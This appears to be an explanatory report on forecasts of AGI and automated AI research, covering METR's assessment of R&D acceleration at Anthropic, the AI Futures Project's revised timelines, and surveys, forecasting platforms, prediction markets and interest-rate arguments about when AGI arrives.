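The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered only one task, and no group worked without AI. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed, Fable 5's total speedup over working without AI would be about 3.6-fold.

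Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated revenue, on the theory that customers pay more for more capable AI. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first has an Automated Coder, then calculates when revenue will reach that amount. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for customers, so it is a poor guide to whether AI can replace programmers.

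Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all of them, and the group acknowledged that its choices might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its members' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder differed much more:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
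|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Models with a feedback loop

A simple extrapolation leaves out the effect of AI on the pace of research. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the successor to Cotra's biological anchors, AI can perform a growing share of cognitive tasks as effective compute increases. Some of those tasks are in hardware and software research, so automating them makes chips and algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute further. Automation also increases economic growth and investment, which raise effective compute too. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The model includes bottlenecks,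 so when AI has automated most tasks, the ones that still need people limit total output.

Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, covers the wider economy in more detail by combining a model of AI development with one of economic growth. Investment pays for chips and research, the resulting increase in effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested. The model also includes adjustment costs, because an economy can't suddenly build ten times as many chip factories. GATE is useful for studying how much investment would be worthwhile if AI could automate a given share of work. It can't show how much effective compute that automation would take, because the user has to supply that assumption.

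The AI Futures Model concentrates on what happens inside an AI company and has three stages:

1. AI automates programming. As the share of coding tasks it can do grows, researchers can run their experiments sooner. This stage ends with the Automated Coder.
2. AI learns to choose and interpret experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as the median researcher's. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.
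3. The automated researchers improve AI more widely, until it matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task (TED-AI) and then surpasses them.

In August 2026 the group changed the model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms. This made very fast progress through the last stage less likely. The model still leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips. Lifland speeds up his own forecasts to account for this.

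### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so the compute available for experiments limits what additional labor can achieve. Greenblatt represents this with a formula in which

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes a company's labor ten times as productive but experiment compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. A hundredfold increase in labor productivity gives only a 13-fold speedup. These speedups may be overestimates, because in this formula more labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If some experiments are indispensable, progress has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers there are.

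The effect on overall progress is smaller still, because overall progress also depends on bigger training runs. Suppose algorithms and training compute each supply half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a labor uplift of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4.

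Cotra made a similar calculation with equal weights for labor and compute, and got an uplift of 4 to 9. She raised this to roughly 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the pace. She compared the result to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would get in one another's way.

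Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that the rate of progress falls in proportion to S^d as the easy ideas run out. Suppose too that AI does all the research, and that doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips,

rate of software progress ∝ S^0.55 / S^d = S^(0.55 − d)

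If d is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 19% faster, and the acceleration sustains itself. If d is 0.8, each doubling makes progress 16% slower, and the acceleration fades unless the company adds chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, discussed this question in July 2026. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI improving AI in a repeating cycle.

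### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, forecasters had to guess how much AI was speeding up research at a leading laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave them an outside estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

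METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

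Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this number might be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tailors its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturation.

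METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR had evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

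Readers can't check how METR arrived at the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, but the analysis behind that finding is also missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and improving models. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

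In a document published in August, Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic later wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

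### The AI Futures Project's revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. They estimated that the use of AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's figures imply roughly the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7, which gives about 1.7 times the old rate.

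Such an acceleration was very unlikely according to their own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

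They used several methods to reach the new date:

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
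| A toy model by Tom Davidson, if software feedback sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The toy model is much simpler than Davidson's 2023 model and predicts superintelligence within about a year. The February date comes from running the AI Futures Model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI sped up progress by close to 1.7-fold in November 2026. In most of these runs, AI already chooses experiments about as well as a median researcher. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November is slower than in most of the runs that matched November alone.

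These methods depend heavily on the same evidence. The self-reports, the levels of automation and the acceleration all come from Anthropic, so if conditions there are unusual or METR overestimated AI's contribution, most of the dates are too early.

Discarding the runs that don't match also treats METR's estimate as correct, when an alternative explanation for the surprise is that the estimate is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives such an acceleration a 4% chance in advance. Suppose METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. The probability that it is real is then

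(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The 80% and 10% are invented, and someone who already doubted the August model would start with more than 4%, but the calculation shows why one surprising measurement shouldn't completely replace earlier beliefs. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their model's error but could not settle on one. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

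Mowshowitz (2026) was less surprised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He pointed out that AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months, while outsiders such as Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Even so, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

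### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

An alternative explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a discussion thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the ECI trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but steepened by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody had credited OpenAI's speedup to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it. Anthropic's speedup might likewise have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later than OpenAI did. In that case, its progress could continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

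METR accepted that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, so its view is partly compatible with this. It disagrees about the cause of the current pace, based on evidence it can't publish.

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR had ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

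That would reduce the labor uplift needed to explain METR's result. In the earlier example, software progress had to triple, which required an uplift of 7.4. If experiment compute is twice its trend, it speeds up software progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Labor must then supply the remaining factor of 2.2, which requires an uplift of about 4.2. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that accounting for such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

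In METR's defense, AI would still have caused the acceleration indirectly if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because an acceleration that depends on more chips is less likely to compound. Software can improve as fast as researchers find ideas, while a company can increase its experiment compute only as fast as it can buy chips or take them from other uses.

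Tadepalli's other target was the self-reports. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the answer had reached 12-fold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra noted how well they matched her estimate of 10. Tadepalli had earlier used a speedup of 7 to explain METR's result, and now worked out what it would imply. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company would accept losing a fraction x of its experiment compute to keep a labor uplift of u if

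(1 − x)^0.45 × u^0.55 = 1

With u = 7, x is 91%. Tadepalli also calculated that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, and doubted that many people at Anthropic would agree.

OpenAI had asked its researchers a question like this for its November report on research automation. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Putting x = 0.3 into the formula gives an uplift of about 1.3, and Tadepalli got the same result from the staffing answer. That uplift would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast.

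The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out any help that researchers already got from that model, so the total uplift at OpenAI is higher than 1.3. If GPT-5.2 had made them 1.5 times as fast, the total would be about 2. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI in automating its research. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably slightly higher than the survey implies.

OpenAI's other results fit a moderate uplift better than a 12-fold one. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If such tasks made up all of a researcher's work and checking the results took no time, handing over 46% of the work would make the researcher 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. A 12-fold speedup requires AI to save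 about 92% of the researcher's time. But the share of tasks the agents complete alone doubled in seven months, and the speedup grows more quickly as automation approaches 100%. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the speedup from 5-fold to 10-fold.

Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's latest models have nearly caught up with the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI-assisted research gave a decisive lead, the company with the strongest internal models should be extending its lead. Tadepalli acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may be further ahead with unreleased models.

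In September, before METR's assessment, the futurist Naam (2026) made the sceptical case against recursive self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. METR has since reported the kind of acceleration that sceptics could say was missing at the time, but only at one company and only to about twice the earlier rate. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising, and one year's increase can't show whether it will.

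### From automated AI research to AGI

METR's evidence concerns AI research, but TED-AI must also match the best lawyers, managers and scientists. The AI Futures Model assumes that getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI is a matter of more AI research, which automated researchers would complete quickly. Tadepalli objects that many people who forecast a late arrival dispute this assumption. They expect progress in other fields to depend on data that AI companies don't have, or on tasks whose results are hard to judge, so faster research at Anthropic is not evidence against their view.

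The usual reply is that better AI researchers would find ways to learn from less data and to train on tasks without clear answers. Patel moved his forecast forward for a similar reason. The reply is plausible for abilities that depend on better algorithms. It is weaker where learning requires waiting for real-world results, such as those of a clinical trial or a business plan, because faster AI research does not speed those up.

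The disagreement has a large effect on the probability of AGI by a given date. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive early enough in 2027 for TED-AI to follow that year. One thinks there is a 70% chance that TED-AI would then follow before the end of the year, which gives an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The other thinks a shortage of data would make that only 10% likely, which gives 6%.

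## What AI researchers, forecasting panels and markets say

A handful of people choose the inputs to the AI Futures Project's models. Surveys, forecasting platforms and markets draw on hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom use no model. The middle dates from these sources for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2030 to 2116.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first two rounds it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to every researcher whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. The results of the first three rounds appear in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and the 2023 report by Grace and colleagues.

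| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the next survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues checked whether the four extra venues explained the change and found no notable effect. Estimates for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and it moved later for 11 of them.

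Researchers' predicted dates have not moved steadily closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people in 2019 who had first answered in 2016, and their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 with a median between 2040 and 2050, which is close to the 2023 result, although the earlier poll used a lower threshold.

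AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the views of respondents in the fourth round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. The estimate in the 2024 survey was later, about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

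Because response rates were low, the people who answered may not be typical of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that any bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the team offered payment, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Geography produced the clearest bias in the dates. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

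### Every task or every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation better and more cheaply too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents in all three surveys put it more than sixty years later. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is between groups and not necessarily within any one respondent's views.

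Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the seventy-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who got the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or collapses. But disruption would have to be likely and severe to account for the whole gap. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until the question mentioned occupations. Others may have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility, and estimated how long employers and regulators would take to accept, for example, a robot surgeon.

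The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to have it in mind when dating the automation of all jobs. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare (56), so many respondents evidently named work like their own.

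80,000 Hours suggests that respondents were thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people might keep even if machines were better at everything. They were told in the question to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, but they may not have done so.

Respondents also gave a date of 2050 for machines solving famous mathematical problems, three years later than their date for machines beating people at *every* task. Human mathematicians had not solved those problems either, so machines could in principle reach HLMI before solving them. Still, the gap suggests that respondents gave an overall date without checking it against their dates for individual tasks.

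### Asking for years or for probabilities

The answers also depend on whether respondents supplied years or probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and published the raw answers. The medians were:

| Milestone | Respondents who supplied years | Respondents who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
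| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents who were given a list of years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far away as those who were asked for years. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves, with 34 years for the first group and 17 for the second. They had seen the effect in earlier surveys and give the two ways of asking equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate. The list may suggest to respondents which dates are reasonable, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

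The two effects add up. In random samples of the same population, the typical AI researcher asked about HLMI in years gave even odds by 2043, while the typical researcher asked about FAOL in probabilities gave a 10% chance by 2073. A journalist who had only one of these sets of answers could report it as the typical AI researcher's view.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

The published medians also depend on how the analyst combines the answers. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses at least one of the points. Adamczewski gives an example in which a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed.

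Averaging matters much more. Suppose that five people give these probabilities that AI can do every job by some early year, and then by a later one:

| | Answers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 0%, 0%, 5%, 60%, 95% | 32% | 5% |
| Later year | 5%, 60%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 72% | 95% |

The average is higher than the median for early years because a few confident optimists pull it up, and lower for later years because a few holdouts pull it down. Adamczewski found such a split in the actual answers. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents was near 0% and another near 100%, so almost nobody's answer was close to an average near the middle.

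He also considered averaging odds instead of probabilities, which gives more weight to extreme answers. With answers of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. The odds method takes the square root of the product of the odds, 1/99 and 1/9, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If the lower answer falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the odds method gives 1.0%. The method doesn't work on the survey data because many fitted curves reach 0% or 100%, and one such curve is enough to make the average 0% or 100%.

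Adamczewski's preferred summary pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and takes the median:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL median differs by six years from the published 2116. He has very little confidence that taking the median is better than averaging, so 2073 is not a correction of 2047. He is more confident that a summary should show how much people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Respondents seem to underestimate this spread. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

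Adamczewski also found that the HLMI result has been reported far more widely than the FAOL result, which makes researchers look more confident of an early date than their answers imply.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP's members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The panel includes superforecasters, most of whom qualified through their accuracy in earlier tournaments forecasting world events.

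The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement on AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together, these answers work out to about a 40% chance by 2050 and an unconditional median near 2057. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median year of 2047, which means a 40% chance by then.

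These are only approximations, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it comes this century, at 20%, 80% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' unconditional probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 64% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The figure of 2057 also assumes that probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065.

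The panel's other answers help explain its late dates. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Experts therefore expect about two decades between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outperforms top professionals in every office job. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effects would at least match those of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although comparing an average with a median is imprecise. Some panelists must expect AI to change the world enormously without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

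### Metaculus

The best-known running forecast of AGI comes from a question on Metaculus. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when a developer would publicly announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges ask hard questions and can send images and audio as well as text
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
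- answer at least 75% of the exam questions in every subject of a standard collection, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a standard programming test at the first attempt

These tests have clear outcomes, which makes the question easier to settle than most. Leading models averaged over 90% on the exam collection in 2024, so most of the remaining difficulty lies in the model car and the long conversation.

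The forecast has moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | – | October 2033 | – |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

In 2020 the median was about fifty years away. The latest figures, from Metaculus, combine about 1,900 people's predictions. A companion question with easier tests and no robotics has a median of September 2027, which suggests that the harder tests and the robotics requirement add about three years.

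Few of these forecasters think that AGI might never arrive. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1.7% chance that nobody would meet the conditions before 2200. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that their panel would not agree on AGI before 2100. Some of that difference must come from the questions, since a panel can keep disagreeing about whether a system counts as AGI, but there is little room to disagree about whether the model car in the Metaculus question is finished.

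### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters answered the same Metaculus question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 of them gave a median chance of 25% by 2048. This is hard to reconcile with the 13% chance of AGI by 2070 that superforecasters in the same tournament gave on a different question, and is further evidence of how much the wording affects forecasts. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 using Metaculus's definition.

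FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how the forecasts of about a dozen well-known people, including company leaders and researchers, have changed. The milestone is when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Between 2023 and 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved theirs later, as Metaculus did. Everyone who published a new date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

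Swings like these are hard to avoid when the evidence changes, but a forecaster should not be able to predict them. Someone who expects, by next spring, to put the chance of AGI by 2030 at either 30% or 50%, each equally likely, should put it at 40% today. FutureSearch's author admitted having a good idea of which way the next revision would go, which is a reason to revise the forecast immediately.

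### Prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price reflects how likely they think it is. In December 2025, the Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus question, had an expected date of 2036. Metaculus's median at about that time was 2033. The forecasts differ less than these dates suggest, because Manifold's figure is an average over all possible dates, and a long tail of late dates makes the average later than the median.

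Manifold's traders use play money, so they have little to lose by being wrong. Real money would create a different problem for such distant events. If a safe investment earns 4% a year, a trader who is certain that a contract will pay $1 in ten years should pay no more than

$1 / 1.04^10 ≈ $0.68

Unless the market pays interest on deposits, a trader who is certain of the outcome may therefore pay only 68 cents. Traders might also doubt that their winnings will be worth much in a world with AGI, or that the company running the market will still exist to pay them out.

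### Interest rates

Bond markets are far larger, and their investors have strong reasons to think about the next thirty years. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that expectations of AGI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have even less. Both would rather spend now, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. A standard formula is

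r ≈ ρ + γg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and m is the yearly risk of extinction. The economists pointed out that long-term real rates were low at the start of 2023, and concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or catastrophic, within thirty years.

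How much should rates rise? Take ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, which give a rate of 3%. A small group of Metaculus forecasters expects the world economy to be growing about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. If consumption keeps pace, the rate becomes 8.4%. Now consider a bond that pays $1, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years, and suppose that any AGI arrives in ten:

| What investors expect | Price today | Yearly yield |
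|---|---|---|
| No AGI | $0.41 | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of AGI, then growth of 7.4% | $0.36 | 3.5% |
| 20% chance of AGI, then growth of 30% | $0.33 | 3.8% |
| AGI for certain, then growth of 7.4% | $0.15 | 6.6% |

A 20% chance of AGI adds less than one percentage point to the yield on a thirty-year bond, however fast the economy would then grow, because in the other 80% of cases the bond keeps its full value. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole are not confident of AGI within ten years, but weak evidence that they give it no chance. The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025. That rise is more than large enough to include the effect of a 20% chance of AGI, but heavy government borrowing and central-bank policy could also explain it.

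Critics dispute the theory as well as the numbers. People who expect AI to take their jobs, or who are unsure whether AGI will make them rich or poor, have good reason to save *more*, which pushes interest rates down. Most investors may also not have thought the matter through, and the few who have cannot move a market worth trillions of dollars by themselves. Chow and his co-authors accept that markets can be wrong, but reply that anyone who thinks they are should be able to profit, for example by betting against long-term bonds.

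In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the link by looking at American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had persuaded investors that rapid growth was coming sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors came to expect less growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. The fall would also fit the critics' view that people respond to AI by saving more. Because economists disagree about whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates, the rates are weak evidence of when investors expect it.

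### Why the dates differ by decades

| Group | Date of forecast | Target | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Metaculus's AGI | 2048 | – |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Metaculus's AGI | About 2029 | – |
| AI Impacts respondents | Late 2023 | HLMI | About 2032 | 2047 |
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | – |
| LEAP experts, condition removed | Spring 2026 | LEAP's AGI | About 2042 | About 2057 |
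| Metaculus users | October 2026 | Metaculus's AGI | March 2028 | November 2030 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. LEAP's experts and Metaculus's users answered within six months of each other, but their medians are about 27 years apart. A system could assemble the model car and pass the other Metaculus tests long before it outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and managers at nearly everything they do. But the tournament superforecasters, Samotsvety and Metaculus's users all used the same definition, and the dates by which they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving still differ by twenty years.

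Some of that difference comes from when each group answered. The superforecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT, and Samotsvety's dates moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. By November 2026, everyone at the AI Futures Project who gave a forecast thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and many may have changed their minds since.

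People who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to work at an AI company, join Samotsvety or answer Metaculus questions about AGI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and more than half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Some of this optimism may come from experience. Among the staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The survey cannot separate what the staff believed before they joined from what they learned there.

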